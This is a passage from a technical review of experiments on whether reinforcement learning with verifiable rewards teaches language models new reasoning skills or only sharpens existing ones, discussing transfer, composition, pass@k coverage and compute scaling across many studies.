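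A defender of the sharpening hypothesis can reply that RLVR also amplifies general habits, such as checking one's work. Suppose checking raises a base model's chance of solving an unfamiliar kind of problem from 20% to 40%, but the model checks in only a tenth of its responses. Its accuracy is then 22%. If training on other kinds of problems makes it check every time, its accuracy on the unfamiliar kind rises to 40%, even though it has learned no new skill.

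In this example, the base model would solve nearly every such problem at least once in 64 attempts. Researchers therefore need to measure base coverage on the transfer problems, because a gain in accuracy can't separate the hypotheses if coverage was already high. They also need to use supervised learning to train a second copy of the base model on the same problems. If that copy transfers equally well, the gain came from practice on those problems and not from reinforcement learning in particular. A third useful control is reinforcement learning on problems that don't require the skill, since a habit that any such training strengthens should appear in the resulting model too.

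### Three kinds of unfamiliar problem

*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of transfer in mathematics, adapted from Margaret Boden's account of creativity. The examples come from the paper.

| What is new | Training problem | Test problem |
|---|---|---|
| A harder instance | Count the rectangles that the sides and diagonals of a regular octagon can form | Do the same for a regular 12-sided polygon |
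| A new composition | Find the greatest common divisor of two integers; separately, find the roots of a polynomial | Find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials |
| A new method | Count the five-letter words that three c's, two a's and two t's can form | Count the n-letter words that n − 1 copies each of three letters can form |

In the last row, a model can solve the training problem by listing cases. Listing works poorly for a general n, but a short argument gives the answer. Three letters form 3^n words of length n, and only three of them need n copies of a single letter, so the answer is 3^n − 3.

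The categories overlap. A model trained on chains of two operations that then solves chains of four has handled both a harder instance and a new composition.

### From two functions to longer chains

Yuan and colleagues tested composition with 25 invented text functions, which they gave meaningless names such as func_16 so that a model could not guess from the names what the functions did. One function puts brackets around every character, and another removes a character that repeats the one before it. The result can depend on their order. Starting from "aab", removing repeats and then adding brackets gives «a»«b», but adding the brackets first gives «a»«a»«b», which has no adjacent repeats to remove.

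They began with the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and had it solve single-function problems with the function definitions shown. They then fine-tuned it on its correct solutions with the definitions removed, so that it had to memorise each function. This fine-tuned model is the base model for the comparison. They then split the functions into two groups, using problems from one group for reinforcement learning and problems from the other for testing. The base model had therefore already learned every function in the test, but none of those functions appeared in the reinforcement learning problems.

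Reinforcement learning on single functions raised accuracy on single-function problems to about 90%, but accuracy stayed below 25% on pairs and near zero on longer chains. Reinforcement learning on pairs raised accuracy to 64% on unseen pairs, from 5% to about 30% on chains of three, and from 1% to about 15% on chains of four.

If composing functions only required getting each step right, a model with 90% accuracy on single functions should solve about 81% of pairs and 73% of chains of three. Yuan and colleagues had another model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, classify the errors on chains of three. After training on single functions only, more than half of the responses ignored the composition, for example by working through just one function, and over 35% misread how the functions were nested. After reinforcement learning on pairs, no response ignored the composition. The model solved 28.1% of the problems,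 and in 55% of responses it handled the composition correctly but got an individual function wrong.

This counts against the idea that reinforcement learning strengthened a general habit, because the single-function run used the same algorithm but barely improved performance on chains. A defender of sharpening could reply that reinforcement learning strengthened a more specific habit. Llama had surely seen nested functions in pretraining, and fine-tuning on single functions may have taught it to apply one function and stop. Reinforcement learning would then have restored an old skill, which may also explain some of the gains in Wang and colleagues' work on Lean specifications. Testing the original Llama model on nested functions, with the definitions in the prompt, would help settle this.

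The supervised comparison used repeated rounds of rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model on its own correct solutions and discards the wrong ones. Trained on the same pairs, the model reached only 15% on unseen pairs and never exceeded 2.6% on chains of three, so training on pairs was not enough by itself. However, GRPO also makes failed attempts less likely, which may explain the difference. The comparison doesn't show how well a model would do if trained on expert solutions to the pairs.

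Yuan and colleagues also measured coverage with up to 1,024 attempts. On single functions and pairs, the trained model's lead over the base model shrank as the number of attempts grew, as in Yue and colleagues' crossing curves. On longer chains the lead widened, and for chains of five it went from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. Yuan and colleagues call this "clear evidence of new skill acquisition".

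A widening lead is weaker evidence than that, because simple reweighting can also produce one. Suppose training raises the success rate on a set of problems from 0.005% to 0.5%, which multiplies the odds by about 100. The trained model then leads by half a percentage point with one attempt and by about 94 points with 1,024, and the base model catches up only after about 100,000 attempts. The result shows that the base model rarely solves chains of five within 1,024 attempts. But the trained model's accuracy on them is only about 5%, so it can solve at most about one in ten of them at least half the time. Few of its newly solved problems would therefore count against a budgeted version of the sharpening hypothesis that counts only problems the trained model solves that reliably.

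The experiment also tested transfer to a different task, Countdown, in which the model must combine several integers into an expression that equals a target number. None of the models had any reinforcement learning on this task. The table gives average accuracy over 32 responses on problems with three integers.

| Supervised training | Reinforcement learning on text functions | Countdown accuracy |
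|---|---|---|
| Text functions only | Single functions and pairs | Near 0% |
| Text functions and basic Countdown skills | None | About 17% |
| Text functions and basic Countdown skills | Single functions only | About 20% |
| Text functions and basic Countdown skills | Single functions and pairs | About 35% |

With four integers, the last model solved about 6% of the problems and the others solved almost none. Practice combining text functions evidently helped with arithmetic, but only when the model already had basic arithmetic skills. This part of the experiment fits the habit explanation well, because the model could already solve some three-integer problems, and practice on nested functions may have made it more inclined to work through several steps in any task.

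### When training on single skills is enough

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* found that models can improve on long problems after reinforcement learning on single steps alone. The experiments used four invented algebraic systems, one based on the moves of a Rubik's cube. Llama, Qwen and Gemma models were trained with GRPO on problems with one operation, then tested on problems with two to five operations. Accuracy on the longer problems correlated with the product of the accuracies on their individual steps, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96.

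The paper gives the example of a five-step problem in which better performance on each step raises the chance of a full solution from 0.24% to about 17%. It treats the lower rate as inability, based on a budget of 128 attempts. With 1,024 attempts, a model with that rate would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once, and the same improvement would look like sharpening.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found much less transfer from training on single operations. Their problems involve data structures. A single-operation problem might ask the model to insert a number into a list, while a composed problem asks for a series of insertions and deletions. They trained one copy of the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B on single operations and another on composed problems, for the same number of training steps.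 The inputs had 5 to 10 items in training and up to 30 in the tests.

Training on single operations helped slightly on series of insertions and little or not at all when the series mixed insertions with deletions. Two other instruction-tuned models, from the OLMo and Llama families, gave the same result on mixed series. Training on composed problems improved performance on both kinds of series. The difference between the two kinds of training was greatest for segment trees, where the model has to work out several branches and then merge them. All the models were nearly perfect at the individual operations, but the copy trained on single operations fell to near-zero accuracy on the full task as the task grew longer. The copy trained on composed problems did substantially better, although its accuracy also dropped sharply with length.

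They explain the difference with a bound on the chance of failing a problem with T operations:

chance of failure ≤ C_T × ε

Here ε is the error rate on single-operation training problems. C_T is the largest value, across all kinds of input, of the average number of times that kind comes up in an error-free series divided by its share of the training problems. If training covers every kind of input in the same proportions as the series, C_T equals T, so an error rate of 1% allows a failure rate of up to 20% over 20 operations. But if 10 of the 20 operations involve inputs that make up only 1% of the training problems, C_T is 1,000, and the bound guarantees nothing at the same error rate. A model that fails only on those inputs would score 99% on single operations and still fail every series.

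These experiments probably disagree because the models faced different obstacles. In the algebra problems, the models seem to have known how to work through a longer expression and mainly needed to make fewer mistakes. With segment trees, as with Yuan and colleagues' text functions, the model had trouble combining steps it could already do. Researchers can therefore test the claim that RLVR only sharpens individual steps by comparing a model's accuracy on whole problems with the product of its accuracies on the individual steps. If training closes a large gap between the two, better steps can't be the full explanation.

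### What the starting model needs

In some experiments, reinforcement learning failed to teach composition even when the training problems required it. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models solved chains of small algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts brought large gains when supervised training had included some two-part chains, but no gains when it had included only the individual skills. The paper notes that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

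*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) found something similar on chains of four text functions. Direct reinforcement learning stayed below 3% accuracy. Supervised training on composed examples reached about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised this to about 50%.

The length of the training problems may explain the tension. Yuan and colleagues trained on pairs, some of which their base model could already solve, so GRPO had successes to reward. The other two experiments used chains of at least three parts, where successes were probably much rarer. Qu's experiment with two string operations also fits this explanation. Three models had learned both operations separately but no compositions, and two of them gained nothing from GRPO. None of these experiments varied only the length of the training chains, so none tested the explanation directly.

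The starting model also needs the individual skills. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) used invented biographies to separate recalling a memorised fact from reading one in the prompt. A combined question requires both. For example, the prompt might name a company's new chief editor and ask for the occupation of the editor's business partner, so the model must recall who the partner is and what they do. They trained the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B by supervised learning and tested it on three kinds of combined question.

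| Supervised training | Familiar chains of relations | New chains of familiar relations | Chains with an unseen relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two skills separately | 35.2% | 28.2% | 24.1% |
| Combined questions | 90.3% | 76.3% | 18.4% |

The model trained on combined questions did well except when a question involved a relation, such as "advisor", that had not appeared in any training question. Cheng and colleagues then trained the models with reinforcement learning on combined questions. The model that had first learned the skills separately improved greatly, including on unseen relations, while the model that had already trained on combined questions gained almost nothing. Models with only one of the two skills did not generalise well either.

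When supervised training used only a tenth of the combined questions, the comparison was uneven, because that model saw about 18,000 examples and the model that learned the skills separately saw about 91,000. But the advantage on unseen relations persisted when the amounts were similar. These relations were "unseen" only in a limited sense, since the model knew from pretraining what an advisor is. It also answered 24.1% of questions about these relations correctly before reinforcement learning, so the training improved an ability the model already partly had.

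### Unseen expression shapes

Longer chains don't cleanly test composition, because a model may solve them by repeating a familiar procedure more times. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) separated composition from repetition by keeping the length fixed and withholding particular kinds of solution. They grouped solutions to Countdown problems by replacing the numbers with letters, so that 9/3 + 1 becomes A/B + C. Expressions that differ only in the order of an addition or multiplication count as the same pattern.

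The usual way of generating Countdown problems would have biased the results. A program that builds expressions at random can write A + B + C + D in 120 ways but A/(B − C/D) in only one, and the usual limit of 99 on the target number also favours addition and subtraction. A model could so score well by mastering easy sums. Park and colleagues instead chose the pattern first, then found numbers to fit it, so that all patterns appeared about equally often.

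One study used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models on puzzles with three and four numbers. The training puzzles in its main test excluded the pattern A/B + C and every four-number pattern that extends it, such as A/B + C + D. The 1.5-billion-parameter model still learned to use the missing patterns, first with three numbers and then with four.

Park and colleagues also sampled the base model with 512 times the training budget. It produced all the withheld patterns, but very rarely on the puzzles that needed them. Training therefore made the model better at using patterns it could already produce. This is good evidence against the idea that RLVR only reinforces the solutions it rewards, since training never rewarded a solution with these patterns. It doesn't refute a version of sharpening that allows for very rare successes by the base model.

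Transfer also depended on the shape of the expression. The table covers four-number expressions whose final operation is division. For each shape, it gives the share of the model's answers using that shape that were correct.

| Shape | Example | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three numbers divided by one | (A × B − C)/D | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Two divided by two | (A + B)/(C − D) | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
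| One divided by three | A/(B − C/D) | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

Park and colleagues suggest that the last shape is hardest because the model must commit to the division before writing the complicated part. A test of mostly balanced expressions would overstate how well the skill transfers.

### When researchers know the pretraining data

In most experiments, nobody knows what the base model saw in pretraining. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) removed this uncertainty in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by pretraining their own 100-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of synthetic arithmetic problems. Each problem has a known number of operations and a setting, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. A solution counts as correct only if every step is right, which rules out lucky guesses.

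In the first experiment, pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. The pretrained model sometimes solved problems with 11 to 14 operations within 128 attempts, but almost never solved those with 15 to 20. Zhang and colleagues then trained the model with GRPO on problems from different difficulty ranges.

On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, regardless of the range of problems used for training. On harder problems, training on 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 by up to 42 percentage points. These included problems with 15 to 20 operations, which were longer than any in pretraining or reinforcement learning. Because the harder problems were defined in advance by their number of operations, the gain can't come from selecting problems on which the base model was unlucky.

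Zhang and colleagues conclude that RLVR extends a model's ability when pretraining leaves room for improvement and the training problems lie at the "edge of competence", where the model fails on most attempts but not all. This would explain why Yue and colleagues found no gain in coverage on familiar mathematics while Yuan and colleagues found one on invented functions. The explanation is falsifiable as long as researchers measure the edge of competence before training.

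They also compared reinforcement learning with further supervised training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, using the same total compute. Putting most of the compute into supervised training gave better results on new problems of that length, but putting most of it into reinforcement learning gave better results on problems with 15 to 20 operations, at both pass@1 and pass@128. Reinforcement learning therefore contributed something to transfer that the same compute spent on supervised training did not.

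A second experiment varied how much of the pretraining data came from setting B. Pretraining included problems of up to 20 operations in setting A, but any problems from setting B had only two. Reinforcement learning then used problems of every length from both settings. When B made up none or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the model failed to transfer its skills to B. With 1%, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations.

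Reinforcement learning here included long problems in setting B, so the experiment tests whether a model can learn to solve them from rewards alone, not whether it can solve them without practice. One per cent is also less sparse than it sounds, since it could amount to 100 million tokens. The result still supports a definite limit on reinforcement learning, which could combine knowledge of B with long reasoning from A but could not make up for missing knowledge of B.

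### New solution methods

Transfer is weakest when a problem needs a method or operation that the model has not practised. *OMEGA* used 40 kinds of automatically generated mathematics problem to test Qwen models after reinforcement learning. The models improved notably on harder versions of the training problems, but gains were limited on problems that combined skills in new ways, and small or absent on problems that required a new method.

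*OMEGA*'s weak result on compositions is consistent with Yuan and colleagues' findings, because *OMEGA* trained each skill separately, which did not work in Yuan and colleagues' experiment either. *OMEGA* also excluded problems that a model could solve by applying one skill after another. DELTA's new combinations were easier because they did not have this restriction, and Sun and colleagues reported much better transfer on them.

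The failure on new methods is harder to interpret because both hypotheses predict little transfer in this case. When a familiar method solves every training problem, reinforcement learning rewards that method, and switching to another would not increase the reward. A more informative experiment would include training problems on which the familiar method fails and the new one occasionally succeeds.

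He and colleagues found a similar limit. After training on composed problems, their model improved only modestly on tasks that required unseen skills, such as organising points in several dimensions or translating a story about clinic appointments into a data structure.

### What transfer can refute

These experiments refute the claim that RLVR only makes particular solutions from training more likely. Yuan and colleagues' model improved on functions absent from its reinforcement learning, and Park and colleagues' model used patterns that training had never rewarded. Defenders of the sharpening hypothesis therefore have to accept that RLVR can strengthen general procedures.

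Transfer can't refute a version of the hypothesis that counts every composition of old operations as old. That version still predicts that RLVR will never give a model an operation it lacks, and the failures with setting B and with new methods are consistent with this prediction. But anyone who adopts this version accepts Yuan and colleagues' main finding and disagrees with them only about whether to call a new combination a new skill.

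The new-skill hypothesis is that RLVR can go beyond the base model, so one well-controlled synthetic task would be enough to support it, even with a small model and invented functions. But such a case would not show how much of the improvement on ordinary mathematics or programming comes from new skills. Natural problems rarely divide into a known list of operations, and pretraining has already exposed large models to many combinations of operations. Zhang and colleagues' 1% threshold may also not apply to large models, because knowledge of related subjects could make up for sparse exposure to a particular subject.

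*Composition-RL* (2026) comes closer to natural problems by joining existing prompts in pairs, so that the answer to one becomes part of the next. On chains of three, training on these pairs instead of the original prompts raised accuracy from 40.3% to 69.4% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58.5% to 78.4% for a 30-billion-parameter one. The models trained on the original prompts already solved many of these chains, so the gains may reflect greater reliability. Testing for new skills would require chains that the base model almost never solves, even in many attempts.

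## What happens as reinforcement learning compute increases?

Most of the experiments so far compare a base model with one trained model. Testing the same model at many points during training shows how the outcome changes as RLVR compute increases, and the two hypotheses predict different curves.

If RLVR only sharpens, more compute should raise pass@1 towards a ceiling set by base coverage, while pass@k at large k stays flat or falls. If RLVR also teaches new skills, more compute should keep making problems with zero base coverage solvable. Yue and colleagues' training run fits the sharpening prediction, since pass@256 on held-out problems fell while pass@1 rose. But that run lasted only 450 steps, and later runs have lasted several thousand.

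The reweighting version makes a more detailed prediction. Its formula multiplies the odds of success on every problem by e^(1/β), where β is the penalty for drifting from a reference model. Some long runs periodically replace the reference model with the latest checkpoint. If training reached the ideal result before each replacement, m rounds would multiply the original odds by e^(m/β). With β = 1, chosen for easy arithmetic, a problem the base model solves once in 100 attempts would reach a 60% success rate after five rounds, and one it solves once in 10,000 attempts would reach 69% after ten.

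Under the reweighting version of the hypothesis, problems become reliable in order of their base success rates, and some that the base model failed 1,024 times become reliable late in the run. Late successes on such problems would therefore refute the budgeted version but not the reweighting version. To refute the reweighting version, researchers would have to find problems with low base success rates that become reliable before problems with higher ones.

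### The saturating curve

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe the relationship between compute and average accuracy with the curve

R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R0 is accuracy before training, C is the compute spent so far, and A is the ceiling that accuracy approaches. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. With R0 = 0.2, A = 0.6 and B = 1, accuracy is 0.40 at Cmid, 0.52 at four times Cmid and 0.58 at sixteen times Cmid. Quadrupling compute from Cmid adds 12 percentage points, and quadrupling it again adds less than 6.

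They held out 1,000 mathematics problems from the training collection and sampled 16 answers to each after every 100 training steps. Their longest run trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 7,400 steps and used 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half closely predicted the second half. By their count, the run was 3.5 times as long as *ProRL*'s, which implies that *ProRL* trained for about 2,100 steps.

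This formula levels off whatever data it is fitted to, so a good fit doesn't prove that the model has a fixed limit. The ceiling is also hard to estimate early, as Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. Suppose a second curve has A = 0.8 and a Cmid 1.5 times as large, with the same R0 and B. The two curves differ by less than a percentage point until compute reaches a quarter of the first curve's Cmid, but their ceilings are 20 points apart.

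The accuracy at which training levels off, A, is also not necessarily set by the base model's coverage. Khatri and colleagues raised A from 0.52 to 0.61 by using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer. This gives the base model no new solutions, so the lower ceiling must have come from the training recipe. The choice of loss function also changed A, while the order of the training problems and penalties for long answers mostly changed how quickly accuracy approached it. A defender of sharpening therefore has to measure base coverage directly rather than infer it from A.

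### What a flat average can hide

Average accuracy could plateau under either hypothesis. Suppose a test has 1,000 problems and the base model attempts each one 1,024 times. It solves 600 of them at least once and never solves the other 400. The table shows three hypothetical results.

| Hypothetical result | Accuracy on the 600 covered problems | Accuracy on the 400 others | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
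| Sharpening only, at the plateau | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| New skills, start of the plateau | 90% | 15% | 60% |
| New skills, later in the same run | 85% | 22.5% | 60% |

Between the last two rows, the model learns to solve more of the problems that the base model never solved but becomes less reliable on the rest, so the average stays the same. A flat pass@1024 can likewise hide equal gains and losses. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) found a related problem in game-playing agents, where a smooth overall trend hid stretches where the trend reversed.

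Khatri and colleagues' curve averages over all 1,000 held-out problems, so it can't distinguish the three rows of the table. Researchers therefore need a separate curve for each level of base coverage, for example problems the base model solves in more than 10% of attempts, in 1–10%, in less than 1%, and in none of 1,024 attempts. They should assign problems to these groups before training, then run the base model again on the last group and remove any problems it solves, since it missed those the first time only by chance.

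### More steps or more rollouts

*ProRL* makes the best-known case for longer training. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, note that *ProRL* reports new strategies particularly in areas where the base model is weak. But larger gains in weak areas aren't by themselves evidence of new skills. A model that starts at 12% has more room to improve than one that starts at 80%, and Wu and colleagues' graph-colouring test showed that a model with a weak starting score can still solve every problem at least once when given 2,048 attempts at each.

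Wu and colleagues counted the problems that two versions of the *ProRL* model gained and lost at large k, which allows a crude comparison of different amounts of training. The later version, which had trained for longer, gained 12 more problems than the earlier one but also lost 12 more. The extra training therefore brought no net change in coverage on those benchmarks, though the later version also used a modified recipe.

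*BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) started from the later version, a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose performance had levelled off after 3,000 steps. The model's mathematics results got worse when training continued with 16 rollouts per problem, but improved again with 512.

More rollouts make a rare success more likely to appear in the group. For a problem that the model solves once in 1,000 attempts, the chance rises from 1.6% with 16 rollouts to 40% with 512. Liu and colleagues add an argument about correct options that no rollout happens to include. An update raises the scores of sampled correct tokens and lowers those of sampled wrong ones, and both changes move probability towards correct tokens. Unsampled correct tokens can still lose probability, because all the probabilities must sum to 1. For a token with probability p, the expected size of this unsampled term is proportional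 to

p² × (1 − p)^N

where N is the number of rollouts. A token with a probability of 1% goes unsampled 85% of the time with 16 rollouts, but only 0.6% of the time with 512.

In a simulation with 128,000 possible tokens, 10,000 of them correct, some correct tokens lost probability over 1,000 updates with few rollouts, but none did with very many. The simulation models a single choice between tokens, so it leaves out the interference that occurs when the same parameters are used for many problems.

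The theory explains how training might preserve rare solutions, which is compatible with sharpening. It applies less to very rare ones, since a token with a probability of one in 10,000 would still be missing from 95% of groups of 512 samples. In *BroRL*, the model improved again after its accuracy had stopped rising with more steps, which is evidence against treating a plateau as the limit of reinforcement learning. However, a step with 512 rollouts generates 32 times as many answers as a step with 16, so runs with equal numbers of steps can differ greatly in compute. Liu and colleagues also doubled the context length from 8,192 to 16,384 tokens after the 3,000-step checkpoint, which may have contributed to the improvement over that checkpoint.

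In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on school arithmetic with either 5 or 64 rollouts per problem. Both settings reached similar peaks, so the experiment did not show that more rollouts raise the ceiling. Using 5 rollouts took less compute to reach the peak, especially on problems that the model had solved at most 8 times in 64 attempts. The result may differ from *BroRL*'s because the models started from different points. When a model occasionally solves an arithmetic problem, even a small group of rollouts can include a correct answer to reward. After 3,000 training steps, most of what remained for the *BroRL* model to learn may have depended on rarer successes. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

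### Does coverage fall first or rise first?

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, argue that training has two stages. In the first, exploitation, the model concentrates on methods it already favours, and coverage may shrink. In the second, exploration, it turns to better methods that were initially rare, and coverage may grow. If this is right, Yue and colleagues measured the first stage and *ProRL* measured the second.

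The argument starts from a single choice between tokens. For token v with current probability π(v), the expected change in its score is

η × π(v) × [(1 − π(v)) × Â(v) − Σ π(u) × Â(u), summed over the other tokens u]

where η is the learning rate and Â is the advantage. If the advantage is simply a token's expected reward minus the average, this reduces to η × π(v) × Â(v). A token's score therefore changes quickly only if the token is both common and clearly better or worse than average.

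Suppose a model must choose between a familiar step, a poor step and a rare step that always leads to a correct answer. The changes in score below are given as multiples of η.

| Step | Chance that it leads to a correct answer | Early probability | Early change in score | Late probability | Late change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 60% | 50% | +0.12 | 98% | +0.001 |
| Poor | 10% | 49% | −0.13 | 1% | −0.005 |
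| Rare | 100% | 1% | +0.006 | 1% | +0.004 |

Early in training, the familiar step's score rises about 19 times as fast as the rare step's. Once the familiar step dominates, it performs almost exactly at the average and its score barely moves, while the rare step's score rises four times as fast.

For coverage to recover, the rare step must still be likely enough after the first stage to appear in some rollouts, and it must lead to a correct answer more often than the familiar one. If the familiar step always led to a correct answer, every rollout would earn the same reward, and the reward would not push the model toward the rare step. The account therefore implies that coverage should recover where the favoured method is unreliable and stay low where it works well. Researchers could test this by measuring each method's success rate before a long run.

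Even a clear recovery would not refute every version of sharpening, because the model could already take the rare step before reinforcement learning. Yao and colleagues call it an expansion when training raises the probability of a correct option above 1/k, so whether a change qualifies depends on k.

In *Ring-Zero*, Tang and colleagues found the opposite order. Their purely pretrained model's pass@1024 rose at first, then levelled off while pass@1 kept climbing. They call the first phase discovery and the second sharpening.

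But other things changed along with the amount of training. The limit on response length started at 4,000 tokens and doubled every 800 steps until it reached 64,000. The training problems became harder after 2,800 steps. Using the required format also earned as much reward as a correct answer, so part of the early rise may have come from learning to finish answers in that format. The later plateau may have occurred partly because the tests had run out of unsolved problems. After 3,600 steps the model solved AIME 2024 problems in 89.1% of single attempts, which left little room for pass@1024 to grow on a test of that difficulty.

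The two accounts may describe different starting points. A purely pretrained model that often fails to finish its answers can improve in pass@k at every k, while a model that already reasons competently has more coverage to lose. But anyone who accepts both accounts after seeing the data can explain a fall, a rise or a plateau. To be testable, each account must predict in advance when the curve will change direction.

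In Cheng and colleagues' GURU models, the direction also depends on the task and model size. The team trained the base models Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on 92,000 problems from mathematics, programming, science, logic, program simulation and table reading. At 512 problems per step, the 7B model's three passes through the data amount to about 540 steps, and the 32B model's two passes to about 360.

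On AIME 2024, the smaller trained model's pass@k curve crossed its base model's at k = 64, while the larger trained model stayed ahead of its base model at every k tested. On Zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to work out who owns or does what, both trained models stayed ahead. Both were trained for close to the 450 steps used in Yue and colleagues' run, so the number of steps alone can't explain why coverage fell in one case and rose in another.

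The Zebra result is harder to interpret than the AIME one. The two GURU models scored 39% and 45% on these puzzles, while models that other groups trained from the same Qwen base models, mainly on mathematics or science, scored about 1% or less. Learning the expected answer format may explain part of a gap this large. The benchmark also gives partial credit, so if the pass@k curves use the same scores, they can rise without the model fully solving any more puzzles.

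Cheng and colleagues also found that raising the temperature or the top-p cutoff recovered some of the trained model's performance at large k. Coverage measured at a fixed temperature can therefore appear to fall as reinforcement learning compute increases, even when the model could still produce the missing solutions under other settings.

### How the base model changes the response

Shen and colleagues used chess to study pretraining and reinforcement learning together, because varying both with large language models would be very expensive. They pretrained models with between 5 million and 1 billion parameters on records of human games, then fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. They then trained the fine-tuned models with GRPO on chess puzzles, giving a reward only if every move matched the solution. The base models for the comparison are therefore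 the fine-tuned ones.

Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, they summarised pass@1 as

pass@1 = f(pretraining loss) + g(model size, pretraining tokens) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

The pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts moves in unseen human games, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount of reinforcement learning compute. Each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount, g, to pass@1. This straight line in log compute approximates the middle of Khatri and colleagues' curve and applies only before accuracy levels off.

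Models with a lower pretraining loss reached higher accuracy at a given dose of reinforcement learning, and models that had seen more games improved faster. The rank correlation between loss and accuracy strengthened from −0.93 at the smallest reference dose to −0.99 at the largest. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share of compute to use for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. A smaller check with a 1-billion-parameter language model, pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mainly mathematical text, showed the same pattern for pass@1.

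Both hypotheses predict that better pretraining helps, by supplying either more solutions to amplify (sharpening) or more components to combine (new skills). The results for repeated attempts are more informative. Pass@16 rose sharply early in training for the 20-million-parameter model but stayed almost flat or fell slightly for the larger ones.

To find out why, Shen and colleagues examined the probability of each legal move. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already ranked among its top three. On hard puzzles, it more often raised correct moves with a probability below 5% into the top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move that the model already favoured. Pass@16 was therefore flat despite changes in both directions.

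They describe the rare correct moves as nearly absent before training. But a move with a probability of 4% has a 93% chance of appearing at least once in 64 attempts, so many of these moves could have been well within the base model's coverage. They also tested whether the trained model was a power distribution of the fine-tuned one, as in Karan and Du's sampling method. Training did sharpen the distribution on average, but the amount varied greatly between positions, and the power distribution fitted only moderately well. These results count against uniform sharpening, but not against a reweighting that uses the reward.

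Bansal and colleagues also varied the starting point, by applying GRPO to checkpoints saved while pretraining a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens. On the school arithmetic benchmark GSM8K, training from the checkpoint at 4 billion tokens raised pass@1 from about 2% to about 18%, and pass@32 also rose. When they fine-tuned a checkpoint on worked solutions before reinforcement learning, the fine-tuning raised pass@32 and the reinforcement learning slightly lowered it. They conclude that direct reinforcement learning expands the model's distribution, and that sharpening arises only when supervised fine-tuning comes first.

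A rise in pass@32 is weak evidence of expansion. If every problem started with a 2% success rate, pass@32 would be 48%, and raising that rate to 18% would bring pass@32 to almost 100% without any new solutions. Yue and colleagues' curves often crossed only after more than 32 attempts, so Bansal and colleagues may have stopped too early to see a crossing. Yue and colleagues also found crossings in mathematics with pretrained models that had no separate fine-tuning stage, so fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation.

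The choice of base model accounts for much of the contrast. From about 10 billion tokens onwards, direct reinforcement learning ended at a similar pass@32 to fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, but in the second case fine-tuning had already produced most of the gain. Reinforcement learning can therefore look like expansion when it starts from a model that has not been fine-tuned and like sharpening when it starts from one that has, even if the final coverage is the same.

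Results from the earliest checkpoints also depended on the random seed. Two runs from the 4-billion-token checkpoint that differed only in seed had almost identical training rewards, but one improved greatly on GSM8K while the other barely improved at pass@1 and got worse at pass@32. Bansal and colleagues report the successful runs for these early checkpoints, which overstates what a typical run would achieve.

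On the harder MATH problems, adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to pretraining increased the gain from reinforcement learning much more than quadrupling the number of parameters did. The content of the data may also explain why Mao and colleagues saw almost no gain with a 7-billion-parameter checkpoint pretrained on 34 billion tokens, while Bansal and colleagues' much smaller model improved after 4 billion. About a fifth of the smaller model's pretraining data was mathematics.

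*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) likewise reports that models don't benefit when reinforcement learning starts too early. It also describes an apparent failure caused by a measurement error. Some early checkpoints learned to multiply correctly but did not learn to stop writing afterwards. Their answers earned reward in training but were marked wrong in evaluation, so the curve showed no improvement even though the training had worked.

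### Isolating the dose

Increasing compute usually changes other things too. Khatri and colleagues increased compute by training on the same problems repeatedly. With their default batch of 48 problems, 7,400 steps would cover the training set almost seven times, so a plateau could mean that the model had learned all it could from those problems. Developers who add new problems to avoid this repetition can't tell whether a later gain came from more training or from more varied problems.

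Changes in answer length also make compute comparisons ambiguous. A model that doubles the length of its answers uses more compute per rollout, so the same number of GPU-hours produces fewer attempts. In Cheng and colleagues' single-domain runs, answers grew longer in mathematics and science but shorter in programming, logic and table problems, so the same number of steps used different amounts of compute in different subjects.

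The effect of compute is hardest to isolate when the training recipe also changes. After the first stage of *Ring-Zero*, Tang and colleagues retrained the original base model on shortened versions of its successful answers, changed how the loss weighted long responses, and removed the penalty for drift. Accuracy on IMOAnswerBench, a set of olympiad problems, rose from 59.3% to 72.7% over these later stages. That gain came from the whole procedure, so it can't be plotted on the same curve of accuracy against compute as the first stage.

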